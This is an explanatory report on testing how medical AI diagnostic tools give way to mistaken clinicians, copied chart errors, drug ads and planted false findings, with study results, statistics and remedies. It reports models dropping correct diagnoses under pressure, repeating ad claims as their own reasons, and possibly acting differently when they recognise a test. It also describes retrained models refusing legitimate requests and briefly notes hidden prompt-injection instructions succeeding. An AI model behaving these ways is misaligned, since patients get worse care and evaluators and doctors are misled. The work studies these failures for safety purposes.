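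Another part of the study gives better evidence because it kept the claim fixed. The team posed each prompt once in neutral wording and ten times with a named logical fallacy. Most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to. A bad argument may be a cue that something is wrong, and a plain instruction in a discharge note lacks that cue.

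### Invented findings in a case description

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025), Omar's team tested models on 300 simulated cases it had written, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. A model failed if it elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining a made-up disease.

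The six models failed 66% of the time on average. The team then added a warning, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. The average failure rate fell to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. Removing the randomness from the models' word choice made no significant difference, so the failures were not just due to chance.

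GPT-5, a newer model, did worse without a warning. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that it adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, and that a single mitigation prompt reduced this to 7.67%. The instructions a maker gives its model can therefore matter more than which model it chooses. A maker that adds such a warning should also check how the product handles rare but real findings, since a model instructed to distrust its input might dismiss those too.

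*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classifies the planted-detail study as unlike real-world use because the false details were intentional. This is fair, since few doctors write invented diseases into their notes. But ordinary errors may be harder to catch. A model could in principle recognize that a disease does not exist, but a real diagnosis copied from the wrong patient's chart would look normal.

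The failure rate is also a poor measure of harm. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) discuss an orthodontic test in which 45 of 100 questions named something that does not exist. They argue that a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol should not count equally, because a clinician would act on them differently. For the emergency tool, repeating an invented sign in a summary is much less serious than recommending treatment for it.

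### Requests that rest on a false premise

Models can also go along with a false premise when they have the information to reject it. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. The researchers asked five models to write a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. Both names refer to the same drug, and the team's earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

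GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. The smaller of two Llama 3 models complied for 47, and the larger one refused for 21. Telling the models that they were allowed to refuse raised refusals from none to 31 for GPT-4o and to 32 for GPT-4. When also prompted to recall how the two names were related, these two models each refused 47 requests and gave the right reason. Both could already relate the names but did not apply that knowledge to the request until prompted to.

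Extra training on 300 examples worked even better on false requests, raising GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 12% to 100% on cancer drugs that were not in the examples. However, the retrained model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, and a retrained Llama model complied with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. An emergency doctor would probably disagree if the tool turned down a quarter or more of valid requests.

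A similar mistake could easily occur in the emergency department, although writing a letter is very different from suggesting a diagnosis and all five models date from 2023 or 2024. A doctor who has just read "allergic to Tylenol" might ask the tool to write discharge instructions recommending acetaminophen instead. A safe tool would point out that the two are the same drug before writing anything.

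### One copied error that looks like several

A model could catch the errors in these tests using general medical knowledge, but it can't use that knowledge to tell that a plausible entry in a patient's history is wrong. The following invented example shows how such an entry could reach the emergency tool.

The man who arrives with tearing chest pain saw a clinic doctor in 2023, who wrote "reflux?" as a guess to follow up, but nobody did. A 2024 discharge summary copied the entry into his medical history without the question mark, and a 2025 emergency note copied it from the summary. When he arrives, the hospital's software inserts all three entries into the new note, and the doctor treating him adds "known reflux". The tool now has four statements from four clinicians, all based on one guess.

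Suppose the man had a 20% chance of having reflux before anyone wrote anything in his record, and a doctor is three times as likely to record reflux in a patient who has it as in one who does not. One such entry raises the probability to 43%. Three independent entries would raise it to 87%, but two of the three entries here are copies, so it should stay at 43%. A tool that counts each entry separately would greatly overestimate the chance of reflux. Even a confirmed history of reflux would do little to explain tearing pain that spreads to the back.

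Models might make this mistake, since they yielded much more readily to three physicians than to one in Zhu's tests. Those physicians were described as separate people, so the tests don't show whether repeated entries in a record have the same effect. A maker could check by adding copies of one entry to a note and seeing whether the ranking changes.

The doctor has read the same history and is unlikely to notice the problem.

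A copied test result could do even more damage than a copied opinion. If "CT aorta normal" is copied from a visit two years earlier without its date, the tool will rank dissection lower among the possible diagnoses, as it should for a new scan. Making the tool more resistant to argument would not help, and making it more open to correction could make things worse. The tool needs the result's date and origin to tell an old scan from a new one.

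### Drug advertisements

An advertisement can change a recommendation without making it wrong. In *Ad-verse Effects*, published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026, Omar and a Mount Sinai team tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 physician-written cases. The models received each case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement, with the same patient details and treatment choices (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*).

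When the models were asked to choose among four named drugs, they picked the advertised one in 35.0% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. On net, the advertisement shifted about one in five of the responses that would otherwise have gone to another drug. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%. The shift also differed widely between developers. According to Inc. Russia, the preprint reported shifts of 29.8 percentage points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about two for Anthropic's.

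HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that the advertisements had no clear effect when they promoted a supplement or a clearly inferior drug. They influenced drug choices mostly when several treatments were reasonable. This is reassuring about immediate harm, but a test that counts only wrong answers would miss the effect, because a tool could have a correct-to-wrong rate of 0% and still favor the advertiser's drug.

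Doctors could not easily spot the influence from the answers. Only 29.9% of free-text responses mentioned the advertisement. Responses that recommended the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. A doctor could therefore mistake a company's claims for the tool's own reasons for choosing the drug.

The researchers did not study whether doctors prescribed differently as a result. An advertisement can change the model's answer only if it is part of the model's input, so a banner shown only on the doctor's screen cannot change it. A tool without advertising could still take in promotional text from a web page it retrieves or a leaflet that a doctor pastes in. People can also hide instructions in text that a model reads, and these succeeded in most of the simulated consultations in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt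 Injection When Providing Medical Advice*.

### Tone, typing errors and spacing

Some changes to the text make no claim but still affect the advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered each of about 200 patient questions in nine ways meant to leave the medical content intact. Some questions came from Reddit, and some were attached to summaries of cancer cases. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, answered the original and altered questions. The team checked whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home.

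Models sometimes give different answers to identical text, so the researchers also reran the original questions and subtracted that background variation. The table shows the remainder in percentage points.

| Alteration | Advice about managing at home changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
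| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The results for dramatic and hesitant language need some caution because a small Llama model rewrote those messages and may have changed how serious the symptoms sounded. This problem does not affect the last four rows, where simple text-editing rules made the changes. Capital letters changed some of the advice, although they have no bearing on a patient's illness.

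Gourabathina and colleagues also altered 1,333 cases written by clinicians, which are closer to what the emergency tool would read. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 5.2 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the alteration and on whether the model received the case as a single text or through a conversation. The models are old, and newer ones may cope better with untidy text. But emergency notes are often untidy, so a maker who tests only on clean text could overstate how accurate the tool is even when nobody is trying to change its answers.

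Doctors may also react to the style of a note. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians and models on cases with altered gender, style and format. A hospital needs this comparison to judge whether the tool is more sensitive to wording than its own staff.

The effects may also differ between groups of patients. After inserting extra white space, Gourabathina and colleagues found about 7% more errors in treatment recommendations for women than for men. An average over all patients would hide that difference, so the maker should report results for women and men separately.

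## Designing a persuasion test for a particular tool

Published rates cannot replace a measurement of the emergency tool itself, because the studies used other models, other instructions and mostly tidier cases. Even the same model can score very differently on two tests. The maker therefore has to run a persuasion test on the finished product, with its real instructions and any literature search switched on. A hospital can repeat a smaller version of the test on its own notes.

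Before the first run, the team should write down which cases it will use, what the objectors will say, how it will score the answers and which comparisons it will report. A team that makes these choices after seeing the results can nearly always find a rate that makes the tool look good.

### Drawing cases from the intended use

Exam questions are cheap, have agreed answers and let the maker compare its tool with published results. But many are public, so the model may have been trained on them, and how often the tool changes its answers on exam questions doesn't show how often it would do so on hurried emergency notes. Exam questions are therefore good enough only for an early check.

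For the main test, the maker draws a random sample of the department's past notes, removes anything that identifies a patient, and cuts everything the doctor wrote after they would have opened the tool. Two clinicians who have not seen the tool's output then agree on the right diagnosis for each case, using what later happened to the patient. This is slow, and the hospital must permit the use of its records.

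Some notes will not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues dropped 17 of 78 published cases, mostly because nobody could have reached the diagnosis from the opening presentation. Dropping such cases simplifies scoring, but it also removes the cases where the correct answer is that the note supports no firm diagnosis. It is better to keep them as a separate group with that as the expected answer.

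A random sample will also contain few cases of the most dangerous conditions. If one chest-pain patient in a thousand had a dissection, a sample of 300 notes would probably include none. The maker can add notes for such conditions and give them less weight when it estimates the overall rate.

Newly written cases are a reasonable compromise when real records are unavailable, provided they are hard enough. Lopez and colleagues also used six unpublished cases based on real patients, but GPT-4o did so well on them that stronger models had little room to improve. Easy cases also leave too few wrong answers to test corrections on.

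The safety case's first claim is about opinions already in the note, so each note needs three versions: one with no opinion, one with a mistaken opinion and one with the correct opinion. Everything else stays the same.

### Recording the unpressured answer several times

A tool can give different answers to the same note without any persuasion. Xiao and colleagues selected questions that three models had all answered correctly with the randomness in their word choice turned off. With a little randomness restored and still no pressure, the same models missed between 2.1% and 6.3% of those questions. If the maker hopes to show a correct-to-wrong rate of a few percent, variation of this size could hide that result or produce it.

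The tester should therefore run each opinion-free note several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out how much the repeats help in a simple example where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with asking each question once, asking twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a method for using a tool's own results to estimate separately how much variance comes from the choice of questions and how much from differences between repeated answers.

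Four to six repeats are enough to estimate an average. With twenty, the number Lopez and colleagues used, testers can also find individual patients for whom the tool fails nearly every time.

The test should use the same randomness setting doctors will get. Miller advises against turning the randomness down for testing. If the tool gives the right diagnosis 60% of the time at its normal setting, turning the randomness off could make it right every time, and the test would miss a real weakness.

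The tester can also use repeated answers to check the analysis, by splitting the unpressured answers into two batches and comparing them as if one batch had followed an objection. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test on two samples from the same model. The earlier method it adapts also included positive controls, where the effect is known to exist. If the analysis finds persuasion where there was none, or misses it in a model known to change its answers under pressure, the team has to fix the analysis before testing the product.

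### Adding a neutral request to re-check

Most multi-turn studies keep only the conversations that begin with a right answer, which biases the results. Suppose the tool is right about a patient in six of ten runs, and the tester keeps those six conversations and objects to the answer in each. Even if the tool ignored the objection and answered afresh, it would be wrong in about 40% of them.

A control group of conversations separates the effect of the doctor's objection from the effect of asking again. After the first answer, the tester sends "please re-check your answer" to one group and the doctor's mistaken objection to the other. In an invented result for the emergency tool, the neutral message changes 12 of 300 right answers to wrong ones, and the objection changes 36 of 300. The correct-to-wrong rate after the objection is 12%, but only 8 percentage points of that are due to what the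 doctor said. The maker should report both figures, because a wrong answer harms the patient whatever caused the change.

A request to re-check hints at a mistake, so it is not a fully neutral control. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4o changed some correct answers after such requests alone. A second control that implies no doubt, such as "please show the list again", would separate the effect of the hint from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

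### Choosing who objects, what they say and how often

A small grid is the most useful starting point. Half the objections come from a resident and half from a specialist, and within each half some state only a diagnosis while others also give a rationale. Zhu and colleagues used a grid like this, which let them tell that rationale mattered more than authority. The maker of the emergency tool should then add the objections that its own doctors make, including "he's too young for a dissection". Each objection is tested in a fresh conversation, so that it can't make the tool more likely to give in to the next one.

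A clinician has to read the mistaken objections before the test, because if one of them contains a new finding, such as a normal scan, it may be correct to change the answer.

**Scripted or simulated objectors.** A script sends the same words to every version of the tool, so the maker can attribute differences in the results to the tool. Unlike a script, a second language model playing the doctor can respond to what the tool says, as the simulated patients of Peng and colleagues did over ten exchanges. But it may wander off the point or invent a symptom, and its choice of words adds variation. Scripts are better for measuring the main rates, while simulated objectors are better for finding weaknesses. When a simulated doctor finds an argument that works, the tester can add it to the scripts and try it on new cases. Real doctors may well find arguments that neither method covers.

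**One wrong alternative or several.** Zhu and colleagues argued for all four wrong options in each question, which shows how much the result depends on the alternative. But an average over four options mixes tempting mistakes with silly ones. It can also understate how often at least one of the four arguments would succeed. With an average of 31.2%, that share could be anywhere from 31.2% to 100% of cases. For the emergency tool, the best single choice is the mistake a doctor would plausibly make that would hurt the patient most. Adding a second, implausible alternative shows whether the tool can be persuaded to give even an unlikely answer.

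**Fixed choices or free text.** Fixed choices are easy to score, but they show the model the right diagnosis throughout the argument. The emergency tool writes its own list of diagnoses, so the main test must let it write one too. The tester can then check whether the right diagnosis is still first and, if not, whether it is still on the list.

**Number of turns.** A single objection is the most common case and gives the cleanest comparison. A longer test should go past six rounds, since GPT-4o typically first changed its answer between rounds four and six. If the messages differ, their order matters too. Joy and Farhan shuffled their four pressure messages in an extra run on six models. Unsafe agreement fell by 1.7 to 7.8 percentage points in five models and rose by 5.3 points in the sixth. Shuffling lets the tester separate the effect of a message's position from the effect of its content.

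### Testing valid corrections as well

Each mistaken objection should be paired with a correction that argues for the right diagnosis when the tool's first answer is wrong. The two should match in length, tone and the rank the speaker claims. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the tool responds to sound reasoning or to better writing. Some corrections should point to a finding the tool overlooked, and others should supply a new result.

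Wrong first answers are scarce when the tool is good. If it is right 95% of the time, the tester needs about 2,000 cases to collect 100 wrong answers. Choosing harder cases reduces the number needed, but the wrong-to-correct rate then describes hard cases. The tester could also create as many trials as needed by inserting wrong answers into the conversation as if the tool had given them. This method should only supplement the natural errors, because a model may abandon an inserted answer more readily than one it reached itself.

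The two rates can be used together to work out when changing answers in response to a doctor's arguments improves the tool's accuracy. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the doctor has the right diagnosis, and suppose the doctor argues whenever the tool disagrees. The earlier formula for the change in accuracy then applies with *v* = *q* and *m* = 1 − *q*. If both are wrong, the tool may replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy the same.

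Let *a* again be the tool's initial accuracy, *f* its correct-to-wrong rate and *w* its wrong-to-correct rate. Compared with a tool that never listens, listening helps if *q*(1 − *a*)*w*, the gain from the doctor's corrections, is greater than (1 − *q*)*af*, the loss from the doctor's mistakes. The two are equal when

*q* = *af* / (*af* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

The table applies this to GPT-4o's rates from Zhu and colleagues. For opinions with a rationale, *f* is 0.312 and *w* is 0.935. For bare opinions, *f* is 0.012 and *w* is 0.196.

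| Tool's initial accuracy | Doctor's break-even accuracy, with rationale | Doctor's break-even accuracy, bare opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 44% | 13% |
| 80% | 57% | 20% |
| 90% | 75% | 36% |
| 95% | 86% | 54% |

A doctor who is right 80% of the time and explains every disagreement would raise the accuracy of a tool that is 70% accurate by about 18 percentage points, but lower that of a 95% accurate tool by about 2 points. The lower rows are only illustrations, because a better model would probably have a different *f* and *w*.

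The formula also assumes independence, meaning that the doctor is as likely to be right when the tool is wrong as when it is right. This may well be false, because an unusual presentation can mislead both, and the doctor wrote the note that the tool reads. If a tool is right 95% of the time and a doctor 90%, listening to the doctor raises the tool's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points under independence. But if the doctor is right in only 40% of the cases that the tool gets wrong, and still 90% overall, listening lowers accuracy by 0.3 points.

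The dependence can also go in the opposite direction, because a doctor who has examined the patient may be right in the very cases where the written note is misleading. The maker can check this by having doctors diagnose the test cases without the tool, then calculating their accuracy separately for the cases the tool got right and the cases it got wrong. Those two figures then replace *q* in the two halves of the inequality.

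### How many cases are enough

If the tool keeps its answer in all *n* independent cases, its true correct-to-wrong rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which *n* cases with no failures would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, it is close to 3/*n*. Zero failures in 300 cases therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%, and zero in 75 gives about 4%.

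Peng and colleagues give a slightly higher limit for the two models that never gave in during 75 conversations, because they used a two-sided interval. Both limits are too favorable to the models, since the conversations came from only three written cases.

The calculation fails when trials share a case. If a tool gives up a diagnosis for one wrong alternative, it is more likely to give it up for another, so the second trial adds less information than a new patient would. With *k* trials per case and a correlation of *ρ* between trials on the same case, the effective number of trials is

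total trials / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The 31.2% figure from Zhu and colleagues comes from 864 trials, four for each of 216 cases. If all 864 were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points either way. If trials of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 864 are equivalent to about 346 independent trials (864/2.5), and the margin is about 5 points. If trials of the same case always agreed, they would be equivalent to only 216. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, which a tool's maker would replace with an estimate from its own data.

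Running the same cases more times soon adds little. Lopez and colleagues ran 61 cases 20 times each, giving 1,220 answers per condition, but at the same correlation these carry only as much information as about 116 independent answers. Unlimited repeats would not raise that figure above 122. The team accounted for the correlation with a statistical model that gives each case its own baseline.

Joy and Farhan estimated an overall rate of unsafe agreement of 50.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.3% to 52.5%. They calculated the interval by resampling whole topics and cases, keeping all the answers to a case together. Treating the 240,000 answers as independent would give an interval about a tenth as wide. Miller likewise found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

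As well as measuring a single rate, the maker will want to compare versions of the tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the correct-to-wrong rate from 10% to 5%, it needs roughly 430 cases per version in which the first answer was right. Running both versions on the same cases and comparing them case by case usually reduces that number. The free software library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters when testing many combinations of source, rationale and round, because a few differences will look significant by chance.

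Small tests can also lead to the opposite mistake of treating an undetected difference as no difference. Peng and colleagues found no significant differences between their patients' five tactics, but they calculate that their test could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more. To claim that seniority has no effect on its tool, a maker should first state the largest difference it would treat as negligible, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin.

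### Scoring the answers and checking the judge

Scoring needs more categories than right and wrong. After an objection, the emergency tool might keep the right diagnosis, adopt the doctor's wrong one, switch to a different wrong one or give no definite diagnosis. Only adopting the doctor's diagnosis clearly counts as following the doctor. In the single-message test by Zhu and colleagues, 35.0% of GPT-4o's answers were wrong when the prompt included a specialist's wrong answer, but just over half of those wrong answers differed from the specialist's.

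Evasive answers also need their own category. In the study by Joy and Farhan, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with unsafe beliefs in 34.7% of its answers, less often than most of the models, but it neither accepted nor rejected the belief in another 36.3%. A score that counted only agreement would make the model look much safer than it was.

The tester should also keep the results for mistaken objections and valid corrections separate. One retrained model scored 90.0% on Xiao and colleagues' combined measure but accepted only 59.7% of valid corrections. Most of its first answers were right, so the average mostly reflected how often it rejected mistaken objections.

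Thousands of free-text answers are too many for clinicians to read, so most teams use another language model as a judge to label them. Before a team relies on the judge's labels, clinicians must label a sample themselves without knowing which condition each answer came from. Kappa is a common measure of how well the clinicians' labels match the judge's. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

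Peng and colleagues had three models vote on how to label each conversation and two physicians label 95 of them. On whether the doctor model gave in, the panel's kappa was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other, as good as the physicians' agreement with each other. But a high kappa on the main outcome does not guarantee good agreement on the others. The physicians classed 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as avoiding the request, and the panel classed none that way. One model had labelled some as avoidance, but the other two outvoted it.

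Joy and Farhan's reported kappa of 0.837 is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from 500 answers by a single model and combines the judge's agreement with two people and those people's agreement with each other. When the team had a second judge label answers from five Qwen models, the two judges agreed on whether an answer was unsafe in 82.1% to 91.4% of cases, with kappas from 0.630 to 0.801. Changing the judge can therefore change more than one label in six.

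Adding cases averages out random differences between them, but it does not correct for a judge that is consistently lenient. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), which compares judges on general conversation and simulated therapy, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores at the usual settings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. The maker should at least repeat the scoring with a judge from another developer.

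A known error rate can be corrected for. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate from human labels how often the judge catches a real failure (*T*) and how often it flags a good answer by mistake (*F*). If the true failure rate is *α*, the judge will report on average

*F* + (*T* − *F*)*α*

Suppose a judge catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. A tool with a true failure rate of 10% would appear to fail 8.9% of the time. A maker that set a limit of 10% and didn't correct for the judge's errors would pass the tool.

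The estimates of *T* and *F* are also uncertain, and the method lowers the pass mark to allow for that. Suppose the judge scores 2,000 independent cases, and clinicians have labeled 100 real failures and 300 good answers to calibrate it. The reported rate would have to be below about 7.4% before the maker could claim, with a 5% risk of error, that the true rate is under 10%. Feng and colleagues also show that if the judge is poor enough, the clinicians' small sample gives a stronger test by itself.

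### Reporting by severity

A single correct-to-wrong rate gives a lost diagnosis of dissection the same weight as one of muscle strain. At least two clinicians should therefore rate the likely harm for each case before the test, on a published scale such as the World Health Organization one that Lopez and colleagues used. In that study, kappa rose from 0.716 to 0.881 when the calculation gave partial credit for near misses, so raters who disagreed mostly chose neighboring grades.

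The following invented results for the emergency tool show what a report might contain.

| Harm if the tool drops the right diagnosis | Initially right cases | Wrong after neutral re-check | Wrong after argued objection | 95% interval for the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or mild | 150 | 6 | 24 (16%) | 11% to 23% |
| Moderate | 100 | 4 | 12 (12%) | 7% to 20% |
| Severe or fatal | 50 | 2 | 4 (8%) | 3% to 19% |

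The tool seems most reliable in severe cases, where errors matter most, but the test included only 50 of them, so the true rate there could be as high as 19%. A maker who quoted only the 8% would overstate the result. The maker also needs the same table for wrong-to-correct rates, and for harmful next steps if the tool suggests any.

In tests by Lopez and colleagues, 10 of the 21 model configurations had no potentially fatal step that they repeated in more than half of their runs. Judging by the published percentages, there were probably only 27 such steps. Zero out of 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 10%, or higher if steps from the same case tend to be repeated together. The maker therefore has to seek out dangerous cases when it draws the sample.

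### Leaked questions, old models and recognized tests

Unpublished notes are the best protection against a model that recalls the answers from its training. If the maker uses published cases, it should report results separately for those that appeared after the model's training data ended. The maker also needs two sets of cases and objections, one for improving the tool and one that the developers never see. If developers keep adjusting the tool's instructions until it passes a particular test, the result no longer shows how well the tool would handle new cases.

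Test results are no longer valid once the model changes, so the report must give the exact model version, instructions and settings. The maker can change all of these without renaming the product. The report should also list incomplete runs. Peng and colleagues left out five models after technical failures, including one for which 32 of 75 conversations ended early. If long, difficult arguments are the ones cut short, the remaining conversations will make the tool look better than it is.

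A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. The written reasoning of some recent models includes remarks that a prompt looks like an evaluation. Exam phrasing, lettered options, perfect spelling and a chief physician who threatens to report the model are strong hints. The tester can remove these hints and send the cases through the screen that doctors use. The tester can then compare the answers whose reasoning mentions a test with the rest. A model may detect a test without mentioning it, so this comparison can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

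A better check is to take real exchanges in which a doctor disagreed with the tool, with permission and with identifying details removed, and replay them up to the objection. If the tool changes its answer more often there than in the scripted cases, the scripted rate is too optimistic for the safety case.

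## Making the tool harder to mislead and still correctable

A maker whose tool does badly in a persuasion test can rewrite the tool's instructions, sample its answers several times, retrain the model or control when the model reads the doctor's opinion. Researchers have mostly judged these remedies by how many right answers they protect. Few have checked whether a doctor can still correct the tool afterwards, so some remedies that seem to have little downside may make the tool harder to correct.

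### Instructions against agreement

The simplest remedy is to add a few sentences to the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. When Joy and Farhan did this with their 20 models, the share of replies that agreed with a patient's unsafe belief fell from 58.0% to 43.9%. About a third of the drop came from vaguer replies, which neither accepted nor rejected the belief. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply fell from 92.9% to 77.8%, so the added sentences often only delayed the failure.

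The wording, which told the models to ignore the user's "comments, opinions, or corrections", would be a problem in a clinical tool because a model that followed it would also ignore a doctor who pointed out an overlooked scan. Joy and Farhan's simulated users are always wrong, so their test can't measure the harm of ignoring a valid correction.

Xiao and colleagues wrote a longer role description with a code of conduct that puts clinical evidence above social compliance. They call this kind of defense inherently limited, but its effect varied by model. It cut the correct-to-wrong rate after three challenges from 58.5% to 7.2% for GPT-4o and from 37.4% to 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 98.5% to 92.0% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. On one question set, the prompted Llama kept 19.7% of its right answers against a senior physician but none against a false clinical argument. Telling a model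 to stand by its reasoning helps little if that reasoning is too weak to rebut the argument with.

Xiao and colleagues tested valid corrections only on retrained models, so it is also unknown whether the role description makes a model more likely to reject them. A better instruction for the emergency tool might be to keep its ranking unless the doctor reports a new finding or points to one the tool overlooked, and to name that finding when changing the ranking. Neither study tested such wording, and the maker would need to measure the correct-to-wrong and wrong-to-correct rates before relying on it.

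### Telling the model that the clinician may be wrong

Lopez and colleagues tried two ways of making models rely less on the doctor's list of diagnoses. The first added a statement before the list that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". The second added a description of the user to the standing instructions, as an inexperienced clinician prone to omissions and errors. They tested each change alone and both together on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

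Without a doctor's list, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in 75.5% of its runs. A misleading list lowered this to 65.1%, and each version of the remedy eliminated this drop. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70.5% to 67.3% after the misleading list but reached 73.0% with the statement of uncertainty. No version removed the large benefit of an expert's list.

The remedy was less successful at restoring the right diagnosis to first place. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash improved little or not at all. Sonnet 4.5 ranked the right diagnosis first in 43.0% of runs with the statement of uncertainty, up from 35.9%, but still below its rate without a doctor's list. Listing a dissection fifth may not help the patient if the emergency doctor acts on the top suggestion.

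The models also became less likely to repeat harmful next steps. On average, the share of moderately harmful steps that they repeated in more than half of their runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, and for severely harmful steps it fell from 7.7% to 0.5%. For potentially fatal steps, it barely changed, from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once before the remedy and between 37.0% and 51.9% afterwards, depending on the version. The test contained so few of these steps that GPT-5 probably repeated between one fewer and three more of them than before.

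Lopez and colleagues suggest that the software ask doctors to flag when they are unsure and pass that on to the model. That would be honest, but it wouldn't help when a doctor is confidently wrong. Software that added a statement of uncertainty to every note would cover those cases, but the statement would sometimes be false, and the model could no longer tell sure doctors from unsure ones.

The team also tested these changes only with lists, not in the later experiment where clinicians argued with the model. Describing every user as inexperienced could make the tool reject valid corrections, since in tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 became less accurate when a medical student gave them the right answer.

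### Sampling several answers and keeping the common ones

Models don't repeat a doctor's harmful suggestion every time, so Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across the 21 configurations, the share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The same filter kept 73.1% of an expert's helpful steps and removed 20.5%.

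The gain for a single consultation is smaller, because the 32.1% includes every step that appeared in at least one of the 20 runs. The filter removes occasional mistakes, but it can make a harmful step more likely to reach the doctor if the model repeats that step often. A step that appears in 70% of runs has about a 95% chance of appearing in at least 11 of 20 and passing the filter, compared with about 2% for a step that appears in 30% of runs. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the fatal steps after filtering.

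The figure for helpful steps may also be too high, because the models had just read those steps in the expert's list. When a mistaken doctor hasn't mentioned the right test, the model has to come up with it unaided and may do so in fewer than half of its runs.

A majority filter would be a poor choice for the list of diagnoses. If the note includes "likely reflux" and the tool lists dissection in 8 of 20 runs, the filter would delete dissection. For dangerous conditions, the maker could instead keep any diagnosis that appears in several runs and accept a longer list. Twenty runs also take about 20 times as much computing, though running them in parallel can keep the wait from being 20 times as long.

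### More reasoning before the answer

Many models can write out more reasoning before they answer, and the maker can often choose how much. With no reasoning, models in the GPT-5 family kept 54.3% of their correct diagnoses when a clinician argued against them. At the higher reasoning settings they kept 93.8%, but the share of valid corrections they accepted fell from 86.4% to 26.3%.

The better setting depends on how often the doctors are right. Suppose the tool is initially right in 80% of cases at either setting, the doctor argues whenever the two disagree, and the doctor's accuracy doesn't depend on the tool's. With these rates, the tool ends up more accurate without reasoning only if doctors are right more than about 72% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, arguing lowers the tool's accuracy by about 4 percentage points without reasoning but raises it by about 1 point with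 reasoning. The rates come from very hard published cases, so the maker should redo the calculation with its own rates.

More reasoning also made GPT-5 less sensitive to a misleading list, reducing the loss of correct diagnoses from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4. Lopez and colleagues found no such pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so the effect does not hold for every model.

Joy and Farhan also found mixed effects. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B took an average of 1.80 more pressure messages to first agree with an unsafe belief. The average increase was 0.43 messages for Qwen3-4B and 0.27 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Phi-4-Mini agreed 0.41 messages sooner, but its reasoning version is a different model, not just a different setting. The reasoning runs also allowed much longer output, which may explain some of the differences.

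### Retraining on dialogues with pressure

Xiao and colleagues also retrained two small models to withstand pressure. They collected answers that DeepSeek-R1, one of the more resistant models in their tests, gave when users pressed it to change a correct answer. GPT-4o checked these answers, and experts reviewed about a fifth of them. The researchers then trained the small models to produce similar answers, using different questions from those in the test.

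Llama 3.1 8B's correct-to-wrong rate fell from 98.45% to 0.16%, and Qwen3 4B's fell from 19.59% to 0.08%. Llama's initial accuracy also rose, from 68.25% to 76.88%. Learning good medical reasoning was not enough to make Llama resist pressure. When the team trained it only on DeepSeek-R1's first answers, without the pressure that followed, it still changed about 94% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

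A retrained model still kept 99.75% of its right answers after GPT-4o had rephrased or translated the challenges, but the kinds of pressure were the same as in training. Retraining helped less on a test of persuasion with general knowledge questions, where the model still lost between 14% and 37% of its right answers, depending on the question set. A doctor's objection that resembles none of the training scripts could therefore succeed far more often than 0.16% of the time.

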